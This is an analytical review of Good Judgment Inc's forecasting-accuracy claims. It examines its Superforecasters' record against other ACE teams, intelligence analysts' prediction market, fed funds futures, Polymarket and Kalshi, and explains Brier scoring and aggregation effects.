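# Good Judgment Inc's accuracy claims: the evidence from intelligence analysts, markets and rival forecasters

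## What the company claims and how forecasting accuracy is scored

Good Judgment Inc sells probability forecasts. A client might ask whether a government will fall before the end of the year, and a panel of forecasters, whom the company calls Superforecasters, answers with a number such as 15% and revises it as news comes in. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers founded the company in 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are You a Super Forecaster?*, which listed sports teams, multinational corporations and foreign governments among the company's customers.

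The company grew out of the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a university research team that Tetlock and Mellers led from 2011 to 2015. GJP competed in Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community. Each year the team selected the most accurate 2% of its volunteers and called them superforecasters, a word the company has since trademarked. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper from the company, explains that its professional panel includes many of the original cohort along with people the company identified later. A result that GJP earned in 2013 therefore belongs to a different organization and a partly different group of forecasters.

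The company's accuracy claims are about its paid panel of Superforecasters. The company also runs a public website, GJ Open, where anyone can sign up and forecast. That crowd is much larger and much less active than the panel. Karvetski counted 14,179 GJ Open forecasters and 219 Superforecasters on 108 questions that ran on both platforms.

The headline claim on the company's track record page, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*, is that Superforecasters "have beaten all head-to-head competitors". The page lists four wins. It says Superforecasters beat the other research teams in ACE by 35% to 72%, and that Good Judgment was over 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to classified information. In a competition with ClearerThinking.org, it says, Superforecasters forecast a new administration's policies better than both the client's experts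 and a crowd-wisdom group. It also says 100 Superforecasters defeated hybrid systems that combined machine learning with the forecasts of more than 1,000 people.

### The ACE tournament

ACE began with five research groups. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), each group built its own platform and ran its own contest with its own recruits, but all five used the same questions. IARPA selected the questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the first months of 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*).

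The groups had to meet accuracy targets to stay in the competition. IARPA wanted them to beat the average forecast of a control group by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth, according to a passage from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* quoted in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). After two years only GJP remained, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters Who Have Turned Future-Gazing Into a Science* (2021).

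GJP's easy win is not in dispute, but the size of its margin needs careful interpretation. According to the company's page on the result, copied in Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season*, the 35% to 72% range compares the simple median of the Superforecasters' forecasts with each rival team's results. GJP set up its elite teams only in the second year, and the rivals left at the end of that year, so the Superforecasters competed against them for only one season, in which 114 questions closed.

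Other sources report the margin differently. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the lead of GJP's best algorithms over the other teams at 40%. Tetlock's book, as quoted by Kokotajlo, has GJP as a whole beating its university rivals by 30% to 70%. Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, repeat the 35% to 72% in a forum post but credit it to "GJ" in general rather than to the Superforecasters' median. In the same post they concede that imprecise language on the company's website had added to confusion about its separate claim about intelligence analysts. All these figures come from the winning side. For details the company refers readers to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), but the text of that article gives neither the margin nor any rival's score. The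 company also quotes Steven Rieber, an IARPA program manager, who says that GJP beat the control group by more than 50%, but that is a different comparison.

GJP's winning entry combined several methods, which it tested on its own forecasters throughout. In the first year it randomly assigned volunteers to receive no training, scenario exercises or a lesson in probability, and to work in one of four ways (alone, alone but able to see the crowd's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market). In the second year it took the 60 best performers, five from each of the twelve combinations, and put them in five teams of twelve. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10% of GJP's advantage over the other programs to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. They credit training with about another 10% and teams and markets with 10% more, each measured against forecasters who went without. The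 statistical formulas that combined the forecasts added a further 35% over a plain average.

The 35% to 72% margin is therefore between whole forecasting systems. The company has a fair argument that the formulas don't explain most of it. Its page says that the Superforecasters' simple median was "virtually indistinguishable" from GJP's best algorithm, which also drew on 1,200 other people. Luck is also a poor explanation, because GJP chose the 60 on their first-year scores and then tested them on new questions. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

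The result can't separate the superforecasters' talent from the effects of how they were treated. The 60 had been told they were the best, worked only with each other, and worked hard, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 in the ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues left open how well the superforecasters would have done without the label. This may not matter much to a client who is buying the combined result, but it matters a good deal for the idea that a Superforecaster is a kind of person who will outperform everyone else in any setting.

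### The Brier score

Nearly all of these claims rest on the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. Take the probability that a forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The average over all forecasts is the score, and lower is better. In the notation of University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, with N forecasts, f for the probability and o for the outcome:

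Score (0 to 1 scale) = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

GJP used the original version, which adds up the squared gap for every possible answer to a question, the "no" as well as the "yes":

Score (0 to 2 scale) = (1/N) × Σ [(f_yes − o_yes)² + (f_no − o_no)²]

An 80% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on the first scale. The second scale adds (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 for the "no" outcome, for a total of 0.08. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.64 on the first scale and 1.28 on the second. For a yes-or-no question the second scale is always double the first, so percentage margins are the same on both, but raw scores from different scales can't be compared directly. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on the first scale and 0.50 on the second, so a score of 0.20 is little better than coin-flipping on the first and quite good on the second.

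The rule rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is p, the score that a forecaster can expect on the 0 to 1 scale works out as

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

and the second term vanishes only when the forecaster states p itself. The first term is out of anyone's hands. On questions with a true probability of 80%, the best forecaster imaginable will average 0.16; on questions at 95%, just under 0.05. An average score therefore says as much about the questions as about the forecaster, and anyone can improve theirs by answering easy ones. GJP's volunteers could choose what to answer, which is why Mellers and colleagues standardised scores within each question before comparing people.

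Calibration is a narrower property that companies like to advertise because it is easy to understand. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Mellers and colleagues measured calibration by sorting forecasts into narrow probability bins and squaring the difference between the forecasts in each bin and the share of events that happened. GJP's forecasters were generally well calibrated but somewhat overconfident. When they gave an event a 100% chance early in the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

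A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose 30% of a set of events happen and a forecaster says 30% for every one. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, because the forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Statisticians call the ability to do so resolution, and Mellers and colleagues found that it accounted for much of the superforecasters' lead.

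### Days, percentages and crowds

Most questions in ACE stayed open for weeks or months, so the tournament averaged scores over days as well as over questions. Under this kind of scoring, a forecast normally stands until its author changes it. Suppose a question is open for ten days and resolves "yes". Anna says 60% on the first day and never changes her forecast, so she scores 0.16. Ben also says 60%, but on the sixth day he reads some news and moves to 90%. He scores 0.16 for five days and 0.01 for five, an average of 0.085, which is 47% lower than Anna's score. Ben's score is better because he updated his forecast, which doesn't show that he is a better judge of the same evidence. Updating is useful to clients, and superforecasters are unusually good at it.

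Timing distorts comparisons even more when the two sides forecast on different days. In ACE's second year, the superforecasters averaged 0.25 (on the 0 to 2 scale) for forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.07 for those made in its last, while untrained volunteers working alone averaged 0.46 and 0.26. Comparing the superforecasters' first-week score with the volunteers' last-week score would make the groups look about equal, even though the superforecasters were far ahead in both weeks.

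"X% more accurate" can be calculated in two ways. If the winner scores 0.102 and the loser 0.126, the gap of 0.024 is 19% of the loser's score and 24% of the winner's. The winner is therefore 19% better, or the loser is 24% worse. Both are correct, and a company can use either in a press release. Kokotajlo worked out from GJP's published scores that Tetlock's "X% better" seems to mean a Brier score X% lower than the loser's. The choice matters much more when the margin is large. If the company's 72% follows the same convention, the weakest team in ACE had a Brier score about 3.6 times the Superforecasters'. If the 72% is a share of the Superforecasters' own score, the ratio is about 1.7.

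The last complication is aggregation, the combining of many people's forecasts into one. If three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 80% and 90%, and it happens, they score 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, an average of 0.070. Averaging their forecasts first gives 76.7%, which scores 0.054. That is a 22% improvement, though none of the individual forecasts has become more accurate.

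Unless everybody agrees, the score of an average forecast is always lower than the average of the individual scores, by exactly the variance of the forecasts, so averaging helps most when opinions vary widely. The company's own study of GJ Open fits this pattern, since the Superforecasters' lead over the public shrank once Karvetski aggregated the forecasts of both groups.

The score also depends on the formula used to combine forecasts. The median of those three forecasts is 80%, which scores 0.04. GJP's best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and then "extremized" the result, pushing the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The rationale is that each person has only part of the evidence and so stays too close to the middle. Squaring the odds of the 76.7% forecast, for example, turns it into 91.5% and cuts the score from 0.054 to 0.007. Had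 the event not happened, the same step would have raised the score from 0.59 to 0.84. Extremizing improved accuracy substantially in ACE, but it is less clear whether it does so in general. One expert told Kokotajlo that, on more recent data, its success in the tournament looked like a fluke.

### Four checks

Any claim that one group of forecasters beat another needs four checks.

For a fair comparison, both sides should have answered the same questions, because easier questions produce better scores. They should also have answered on the same days, because a forecast of a central bank's decision made the day before the meeting can use news that wasn't available a month earlier. Finally, both sides' forecasts should have been aggregated the same way. Comparing a weighted and extremized crowd forecast with a plain average, or with one person's forecast, is partly a test of the aggregation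 formulas.

The fourth check is who chose the questions and who scored the forecasts. A company that does both can, without being dishonest, pick which contests to report, the period and the base for the percentage. ACE does well on the choice of questions, because IARPA chose them and gave every team the same ones, but the 35% to 72% figure is the company's own. ACE fails the aggregation check by design, because IARPA was paying partly for better ways to combine forecasts.

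## The comparison with intelligence analysts who had classified access

The claim that Superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by about 30% goes back to David Ignatius's column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. Ignatius argued that the National Security Agency's drive to collect data was no substitute for judgment. In support, he reported that GJP's top forecasters had beaten the average intelligence analyst by about 30%, even though the analysts could read intercepts. He attributed this to an unnamed "participant in the project" and did not give the scores or the number of questions.

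Other people repeated the claim for years. According to Campbell's *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project* (2015), NPR reported it in April 2014 and attributed it to "one report". The publisher's blurb for Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* omitted the number but still claimed a victory over analysts with classified data. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* described those beaten as "thousands of people in the intelligence services". In a 2017 article, Mellers and other members of GJP wrote that superforecasters had outperformed US intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30%, citing a paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and three co-authors. Four years later, Karvetski gave the figure as "over 30%" in the company's white paper and also attributed the result to Superforecasters.

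Ignatius can't have taken his number from Goldstein's finished study, which covered forecasts made between August 2013 and May 2014. Fewer than 20% of the study's questions had closed when his column ran, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two company executives who wrote about the claim in 2022. They wonder whether he had seen figures from the year before, when Superforecasters worked on more than 100 questions, but say they don't know. The forecasting researcher Christian Ruhl says somebody leaked Ignatius information about the tournament. Nobody has published what he saw, so the claim now depends on Goldstein's study.

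### What Goldstein compared

Goldstein's paper dates from 2015 and remains unpublished. The fullest public account of it comes from technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a literature review that the consultancy Arb Research posted on a forum under its authors' usernames. (Yagudin also has ties to Samotsvety, a rival forecasting group.)

The study used 139 questions from the third year of ACE that also ran on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), an internal market on a classified network. Analysts used play money to trade shares that paid out if an event happened, and the share price served as the market's probability. The ICPM's average Brier score was 0.23. GJP's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower when calculated from the unrounded scores. This figure is better sourced than most of the company's numbers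 because it came from the agency that paid for the tournament.

GJP's best method was a formula called All Surveys Logit. It takes the latest forecasts from selected people who stated probabilities directly instead of trading in a market. It gives more weight to those with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising psychological profile, then moves the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%.

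Most of those people were not Superforecasters. Tim Oliver, who checked GJP's data and challenged Arb in the comments on its review, counted a few dozen Superforecasters and thousands of ordinary volunteers in the pool. Arb asked the company, which confirmed that Goldstein had no pool of only Superforecasters. Arb then corrected its text. The sentences in the 2017 article and Karvetski's white paper are therefore wrong.

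The company has conceded this point and acknowledged that the wording on its website was loose. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler write that it has no data on whether any Superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst, but they stand by 34.7% as the margin for GJP's "best methods". The website only partly reflects this. The copy that Longterm Wiki took in March 2026 says "Good Judgment", rather than Superforecasters, was over 30% more accurate than analysts, but the sentence still appears under a heading about Superforecasters beating all head-to-head competitors.

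In ACE's fourth year, GJP ran a market for Superforecasters only, and the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between that market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. The executives argue that if the two were about equally good, a Superforecaster market would probably have beaten the ICPM too, because All Surveys Logit had done so a year earlier. This is plausible, but the company gives no scores for the fourth-year test, and a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

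### Arb's objections

Arb argued that the comparison behind the 34.7% figure is as much between two ways of combining forecasts as between two groups of people. Goldstein had also scored GJP's prediction market, where volunteers traded using public information, and it did about as well as the ICPM. The plain average of GJP's forecasters did notably worse than the ICPM. GJP did better than the ICPM only when it used a formula to weight and extremize its forecasts.

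Kokotajlo quotes a remark from GJP's side that fits this account. The speaker said that GJP was beating the ICPM by "25 or 30 percent" and that superforecasters were beating GJP's own market by about the same margin. If both statements are right, the two markets were about equally accurate.

Arb also pointed out that Goldstein picked All Surveys Logit after seeing the results. When someone tries some twenty formulas and reports the best, its score is probably partly luck. Goldstein and his co-authors answered that several other GJP methods came within 2% of All Surveys Logit's accuracy. That answers most of the objection, since choosing among such similar methods can't have added much to a 35% lead.

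A subtler worry is that the scoring rule rewarded forecasters for leaning towards "yes" early on. Many of ACE's questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, so they closed early if it did, which left fewer daily scores to average. Suppose a question can stay open for at most two days, with a 20% chance that the event happens on the first day and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance on the second. The true probability at the start is 36%, but a forecaster would get the best expected score by saying 47%, because the first day's forecast determines the whole score if the event happens that day and only half of it otherwise.

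GJP's poll forecasters were ranked under this rule, while the ICPM used a different one that rewards honest prices. If GJP's forecasters learned to report probabilities that differed from their real beliefs, the comparison makes them look slightly better than they were. Arb raises this only as a possibility and doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

### How much the formula explains

That same year, GJP ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of the formula from that of the people. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) studied 535 volunteers whom GJP had randomly assigned to its prediction market. Before placing an order, each trader had to state how likely the event was. The researchers could compare market prices with the stated beliefs of the same people, who had seen the same information, on 113 yes-or-no questions.

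They combined the beliefs in steps, using settings fixed on an earlier year's data. They kept only the most recent 20% of beliefs, gave more weight to traders with better records, and then extremized the combined probability p with the formula

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), where a = 2

which amounts to squaring the odds. The scores, on the 0 to 2 scale, were:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of beliefs | 0.283 |
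| Most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| With weights for past accuracy | 0.217 |
| With extremizing | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

As in Goldstein's results, the plain average did worse than the market and the full formula did better. Using the full formula instead of the plain average cut the error of the same beliefs by 26%. But the formula's lead over the market was only 7% on these scores (the article's text says 12%) and wasn't statistically significant. Goldstein found a lead about five times as large.

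A better formula therefore probably explains only part of GJP's win over the ICPM. If a weighted poll had improved on the analysts' market by the same 7%, the analysts' score would have fallen from 0.23 to about 0.21, still well above GJP's 0.15. The people in GJP's polls, who included Superforecasters working in elite teams, may explain part of the remaining gap. The experiment may also understate how accurate a separate poll can be, because the traders had looked at the market price before stating their beliefs and earned nothing for stating them accurately.

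Oliver raised two other explanations that Goldstein had considered. One is that GJP paid its forecasters in gift cards, and the other is that analysts may trust secret information too much. Neither fits easily with the fact that traders in GJP's own market were only as accurate as the analysts. Those traders could also earn gift cards and had no secret information.

That draw is the closest any of these comparisons comes to a fair contest, and it is impressive that volunteers reading the news matched professionals who had access to classified material. The result may depend on the questions, though. Warren Hatch, the company's chief executive, concedes in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* that his panel's forecasts add little when there isn't much public information, such as when political decisions depend on classified data.

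### Whether the ICPM stands for analysts

Ignatius wrote about the average analyst, but Goldstein measured a market price. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) reports that the ICPM had thousands of participants, several hundred of whom traded often. Participants volunteered and chose which questions to trade on. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that the market operated on two levels according to security clearance, so participants' access to secrets also varied.

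Some features of the ICPM probably made it less accurate than the analysts who used it. Ruhl notes that a classified market can admit few traders, which makes it hard to keep prices up to date. Dana and colleagues found that GJP's market prices did worse relative to stated beliefs when the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices was wide, and when a question had months left to run. Ruhl adds that analysts are specialists, while ACE's questions ranged widely. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the rouble, and some analysts may have treated forecasting as a break from work.

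Selection could equally have made the ICPM better than the average analyst. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate…*, the psychologist Mandel (2019) notes that the market would have attracted people who like forecasting and are comfortable with numbers. They could update their forecasts when they wished and learned the outcomes, whereas an analyst writing a report for a policymaker usually gets the topic and deadline from someone else.

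An official record of analysts' accuracy would settle much of this, but the US intelligence community does not systematically score its estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser complain in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

### The analysts' written reports

Stastny and Lehner tested the ICPM against the reports that intelligence analysts write in their regular work. They took 41 well-regarded reports published between October 2012 and May 2014, each written jointly by experts from several agencies, and turned statements in them into 99 forecasting questions for the market.

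Reports of this kind rarely contain numbers. An author might write "we cannot rule out" an attack, which could mean 5% or 40%. The researchers therefore asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probability that each one implied, with one to four analysts working on each question. They then compared these estimates with the ICPM's price on the same day.

The market was clearly more accurate, with an average error of 0.302 against 0.416 for the reports. The traders had newer information because the questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. This doesn't seem to explain the market's lead, which was largest for the questions posted soonest and almost vanished for those posted after more than 50 days. When the readers adjusted their estimates for recent events, the reports' error fell only to 0.394.

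No GJP forecaster took part, but if the ICPM is more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports, a method that beats the ICPM should beat the reports by even more.

Mandel reanalysed the data and found a serious problem. The five readers had also made their own forecasts before opening each report, and these were about as accurate as the market's, scoring 0.194 on the 0 to 1 scale against the ICPM's 0.188. When they estimated what the reports implied, their score worsened to 0.252, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Their own forecasts after reading the reports scored 0.150, marginally better than the market.

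Mandel argues that the readers couldn't keep their own views out of their interpretations. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the estimates they drew from the reports. The reports were hard to interpret. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the readers' estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points. Mandel concludes that the study actually compared the market with five analysts outside it, and that it can neither confirm nor rule out an advantage for the market.

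His reanalysis leaves little support for the company's inference. It also makes the ICPM look like a weak crowd, since individual analysts could match it. The market's score here equals 0.376 on ACE's 0 to 2 scale, far worse than the 0.23 in Goldstein's study, if he used the same scale. Stastny and Lehner thought their questions were unusually hard, and they used market prices from early in each question's run. A margin measured on ACE's questions may not hold for the questions analysts write reports about.

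### Forecasters against other experts

There is little evidence from fields outside intelligence analysis. Arb found that the "dilettantes" in the main comparison in Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* were experts with doctorates who were forecasting outside their own fields. Yet people often cite the book as proof that well-informed generalists match specialists.

*Predicting experimental results* comes closer to testing the idea. Academic experts as a group predicted the outcomes of experiments better than non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the treatments. The researchers then used signs of effort, confidence and ability to pick out the best non-experts, whom they called "superforecasters". This group beat the experts on predictions that had not been used to select them. The result supports GJP's method of finding talent, but these superforecasters had no connection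 with GJP or the company.

Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues on forecasting disease. The forecasters did about 3% better. Hatch replied that most of the research Arb cited didn't include Superforecasters, which is true, and that the best results come from combining Superforecasters with experts.

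Good Judgment Inc lists the ClearerThinking contest as a win over experts. The contest did include superforecasters, but an Arb author says it did not pit them against experts. He calls it a "nice little study" and describes it as a contest between ClearerThinking, Good Judgment Inc and workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, on Donald Trump's policies.

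## Forecasts scored against futures, prediction markets and events

GJP's win over the analysts' market is more than a decade old. For evidence about the panel whose forecasts it sells today, Good Judgment Inc relies mainly on forecasts of interest rates. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announces a rate decision eight times a year, nearly always a cut, a rise or no change. Traders bet on each decision for months beforehand, so the Superforecasters' forecasts can be compared with the market's on almost any day.

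### From a futures price to a probability

The usual benchmark is the market in fed funds futures, contracts that pay out according to the average overnight rate between US banks over a calendar month. The price is 100 minus the rate, so a price of 95.86 implies a rate of 4.14%. Suppose the rate today is 4.33% and the Fed will meet once before the contract's month begins. If the Fed will either do nothing or cut by a quarter of a percentage point, then

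Probability of a cut = (current rate − implied rate) / 0.25

which comes to 0.19 / 0.25, or 76%.

A futures price gives only an average. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) point out in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* that converting it into probabilities requires assuming just two possible outcomes. If traders see a 35% chance of no change, a 55% chance of a quarter-point cut and a 10% chance of a half-point cut, the average cut is 0.1875 points. Under the two-outcome assumption, that average implies a 75% chance of a quarter-point cut and a 25% chance of no change. This omits the half-point cut and understates the chance of no change by ten percentage points.

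CME Group, which runs the exchange where these futures trade, publishes probabilities of this kind through its FedWatch tool. In November 2026 FedWatch put the chance of a quarter-point rise in December at 95.4% and the chance of a half-point rise at 4.6%, according to EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Puts December Quarter-Point Fed Hike Odds at 95.4%* (2026). Those figures left no chance that the Fed would leave rates unchanged. Yet the same futures price would also fit a 3% chance of no change, an 89.4% chance of a quarter-point rise and a 7.6% chance of a half-point rise.

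Prices also contain a risk premium. A bank that would lose money if rates stayed high may buy protection even if it loses money on average, much as people buy house insurance. Enough hedging moves the price away from what traders expect. Diercks and colleagues suspect this happened in 2025 with options on SOFR, another short-term US interest rate, which implied fewer rate cuts than surveys or the prediction market Kalshi. In the formula above, a premium of 0.02 percentage points shifts the probability of a cut by eight points.

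A Brier score for "the futures market" therefore partly measures the method used to convert futures prices into probabilities. This doesn't matter much to a client who would otherwise look at FedWatch and just wants the more accurate forecast, but it weakens the inference that Superforecasters understand the Fed better than bond traders do.

### The record against futures

The company and the Financial Times have reported these margins:

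| Period | Superforecasters' lead over futures | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Turning points in policy, paper of 2023 | 66% | The company |
| 2024 | 22% | The company |
| 2024–25 | 30% on average | Financial Times, as the company summarises it |
| 2025 | "Approximately twice as accurate" | The company |

The 66% figure is the least useful of these as a guide to ordinary performance. People can identify turning points in policy only afterwards, and markets are likely to do badly around them because traders were expecting the old policy to continue. A test confined to those periods leaves out the long stretches when the market was right and anyone else could add little.

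The 22% comes from the company's review of 2024, which Longterm Wiki has copied, and covers the whole year. The Financial Times figure of 30% deserves more weight because the newspaper has no stake in the result, although its data journalist Joel Suss presumably got the panel's forecasts from the company, which sells them to subscribers. Suss has compared the panel with futures several times since July 2024. Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, a summary of one of his articles, gives the 30% and quotes his view that the outperformance is "looking less fluky as time goes on". Suss also looked at decisions by the Bank of England and the European Central Bank. A later update, quoted in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, found the Superforecasters ahead in 2025, as in 2023 and 2024.

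Days before the Fed's December 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* put the chance of a rate cut at 99% and said that, if the Fed cut, the panel would finish the year about twice as accurate as both futures and Polymarket, a large prediction market. The Fed cut rates, and the company announced a third winning year on 12 December.

By the time of that post, futures had caught up with the panel on the December cut, so any advantage the panel had on that meeting came from the preceding weeks. The company also said that Polymarket had "simply tracked CME pricing". If so, beating Polymarket in 2025 is largely the same result as beating futures.

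With only eight decisions a year, a single one can produce most of the year's margin. Suppose the panel and the market both average 0.05 (on the 0 to 2 scale) for seven meetings. At the eighth, traders give the eventual outcome a probability of about 50% and the panel gives it about 78%, so the market scores 0.50 and the panel about 0.10. Over the year the panel averages 0.056 and the market 0.106, which makes the panel nearly "twice as accurate" because of one disagreement. Three winning years in a row make luck a less likely explanation, but the margins are only a rough guide to how much more accurate the panel is.

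There is no full-year result for 2026 yet, because the Fed's last meeting of the year ends on 9 December. The year should be informative because the Fed was cutting rates in December 2025, but on 4 December 2026 traders saw a 95% chance of an increase, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi traders price 95% chance of Fed rate rise in December* (2026).

### The Polymarket test

Early in 2026 the company published a more detailed comparison, Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*. It responded to Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, who had told *60 Minutes* that his platform was "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Karvetski compared Good Judgment's and Polymarket's forecasts for 25 meetings of the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. For each day on which both had a forecast, he scored the probabilities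 they gave to a rate rise, a hold and a cut.

| Method of averaging | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Over all 1,756 daily forecasts | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| Within each meeting, then over the 25 meetings | 0.102 | 0.126 |

The first method gives more weight to meetings that were open for longer. The second counts every meeting equally, which makes it better for a client who wants to know how the panel will do on the next decision. Both methods give a gap of 0.024. Karvetski reports this as Polymarket being 18% or 24% worse, which is equivalent to the Superforecasters being 15% or 19% better.

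The gap is small in terms of probabilities. If Karvetski used the 0 to 2 scale, a forecaster who always gave 77% to the correct outcome and the rest to one wrong outcome would score about 0.10, while one who always gave the correct outcome 75% would score about 0.125. An improvement of two percentage points in the average forecast may be worth money to a bond trader, but it probably isn't worth much to a company deciding when to refinance a loan.

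The test passes the first two of the four checks, since both sides forecast the same decisions on the same days. Polymarket didn't cover every Fed meeting (it had forecasts for March and June 2024 but not for the meeting in between), and Karvetski says he used every day when both sides had forecasts. The aggregation methods differ because one side is a panel and the other a market price, which is reasonable when comparing two products. Some of the gap may still come from the aggregation formula, as in Dana and colleagues' experiment.

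The comparison has far fewer independent observations than scored days. Karvetski reports that Superforecasters had the better score on 76% of days, but days within a meeting are not independent. If the panel puts a cut at 80%, Polymarket puts it at 70%, neither moves for two months and the cut happens, the panel has the better score on 60 days because of a single forecast. Each meeting had 70 scored days on average. Karvetski doesn't report a margin of error or how many of the 25 meetings the Superforecasters won. If each meeting were a coin toss, a side would need to win at least 18 of them to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The meetings aren't fully independent either, because the same global inflation and US data influence all four central banks.

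Coplan's boast covered everything on Polymarket, from elections to sport, but the company chose to answer it on central banks, a subject on which it already had a winning record. This is enough to rebut a claim of universal superiority, and Karvetski limits his conclusion to central banks. The comparison doesn't show how the panel would do against Polymarket on a coup or a trade deal.

Polymarket may also not have been the strongest market to compare against. Diercks and colleagues say it has lower liquidity and lower limits on how much one person can stake than Kalshi, its US-regulated rival. Low liquidity and low stake limits tend to make prices less accurate, because informed traders have less to gain by correcting them.

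### Kalshi's perfect record

Diercks, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and two academic co-authors found that the outcome Kalshi's traders thought most likely the day before a Fed meeting had been right every time since 2022. According to Fortune (2026), the record runs to June 2025, a period with 28 scheduled meetings. The study also reports that Kalshi's forecasts were a statistically significant improvement over fed funds futures.

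Kalshi avoids the two-outcome problem by selling separate contracts that pay a dollar if the Fed's rate ends up above 4%, above 4.25% and so on. If the first costs 40 cents and the second 22, the prices imply an 18% probability that the rate will end up above 4% but no higher than 4.25%. Diercks and colleagues could use these prices to work out a probability for each possible decision, though they warn that few people trade the contracts on unlikely outcomes and that risk premiums can affect Kalshi's prices too.

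They measured accuracy by the distance between the forecast rate and the actual one, in percentage points:

| Forecast just before the meeting | Average error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Fed funds futures | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Kalshi, average of all outcomes | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Kalshi, most likely outcome | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The bottom row beats futures, but the middle row doesn't. Futures supply only an average, and an average is almost never exactly right. Suppose traders in both markets see a 90% chance of a quarter-point cut and a 10% chance of no change, and the Fed cuts. A forecast of the most likely outcome has no error, while the average is off by 0.025 points, even though the two markets agree. Diercks and colleagues trace the difference to one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. Kalshi leaned towards the half-point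 cut, which the Fed made.

This record doesn't contradict the company's scores, because the two measure different things. Kalshi's record is for the day before each meeting, when the Fed has usually made its intentions plain. It also counts a favourite as correct whether it stood at 51% or 99%, whereas the Brier score would be 0.48 in the first case and almost zero in the second (on the 0 to 2 scale). Karvetski's averages cover weeks or months when the outcome was still in doubt, and each day of hesitant forecasts worsens the score. The Superforecasters could also have a perfect record on the day before meetings and still score 0.102 overall.

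The study's results for earlier dates are less dramatic but closer to what the company measures. About 60 days before a meeting, Kalshi was slightly more accurate than futures. At 150 days, its error was very similar to that of professional forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Its probabilities for Fed decisions appeared well calibrated 28 days ahead and on the day.

No published test appears to compare Superforecasters and Kalshi on the same decisions on the same days. Both have beaten futures, but by different measures and over different periods, so those results can't be used to rank them. A direct test would be easy to run because Diercks and colleagues have released code and plan to publish Kalshi's daily probabilities. An outsider would then need only Good Judgment's daily forecasts.

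### The 2026 Senate races

The company's newest comparison covers elections rather than central banking. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scored both sides' probabilities for 16 races as of 2 November, the day before the vote. The Superforecasters' average score was 0.086, 15% lower (better) than Polymarket's 0.101. These figures assume that Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If she lost, the lead is larger. The company had already sent its forecasts to paying subscribers, so it couldn't have adjusted them afterwards.

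The post gives both sides' probabilities for five of the races in which the panel did better, which makes it possible to see where the lead came from. The last column shows how much smaller the panel's squared error was, on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Democrat's chance of winning | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Panel's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
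| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
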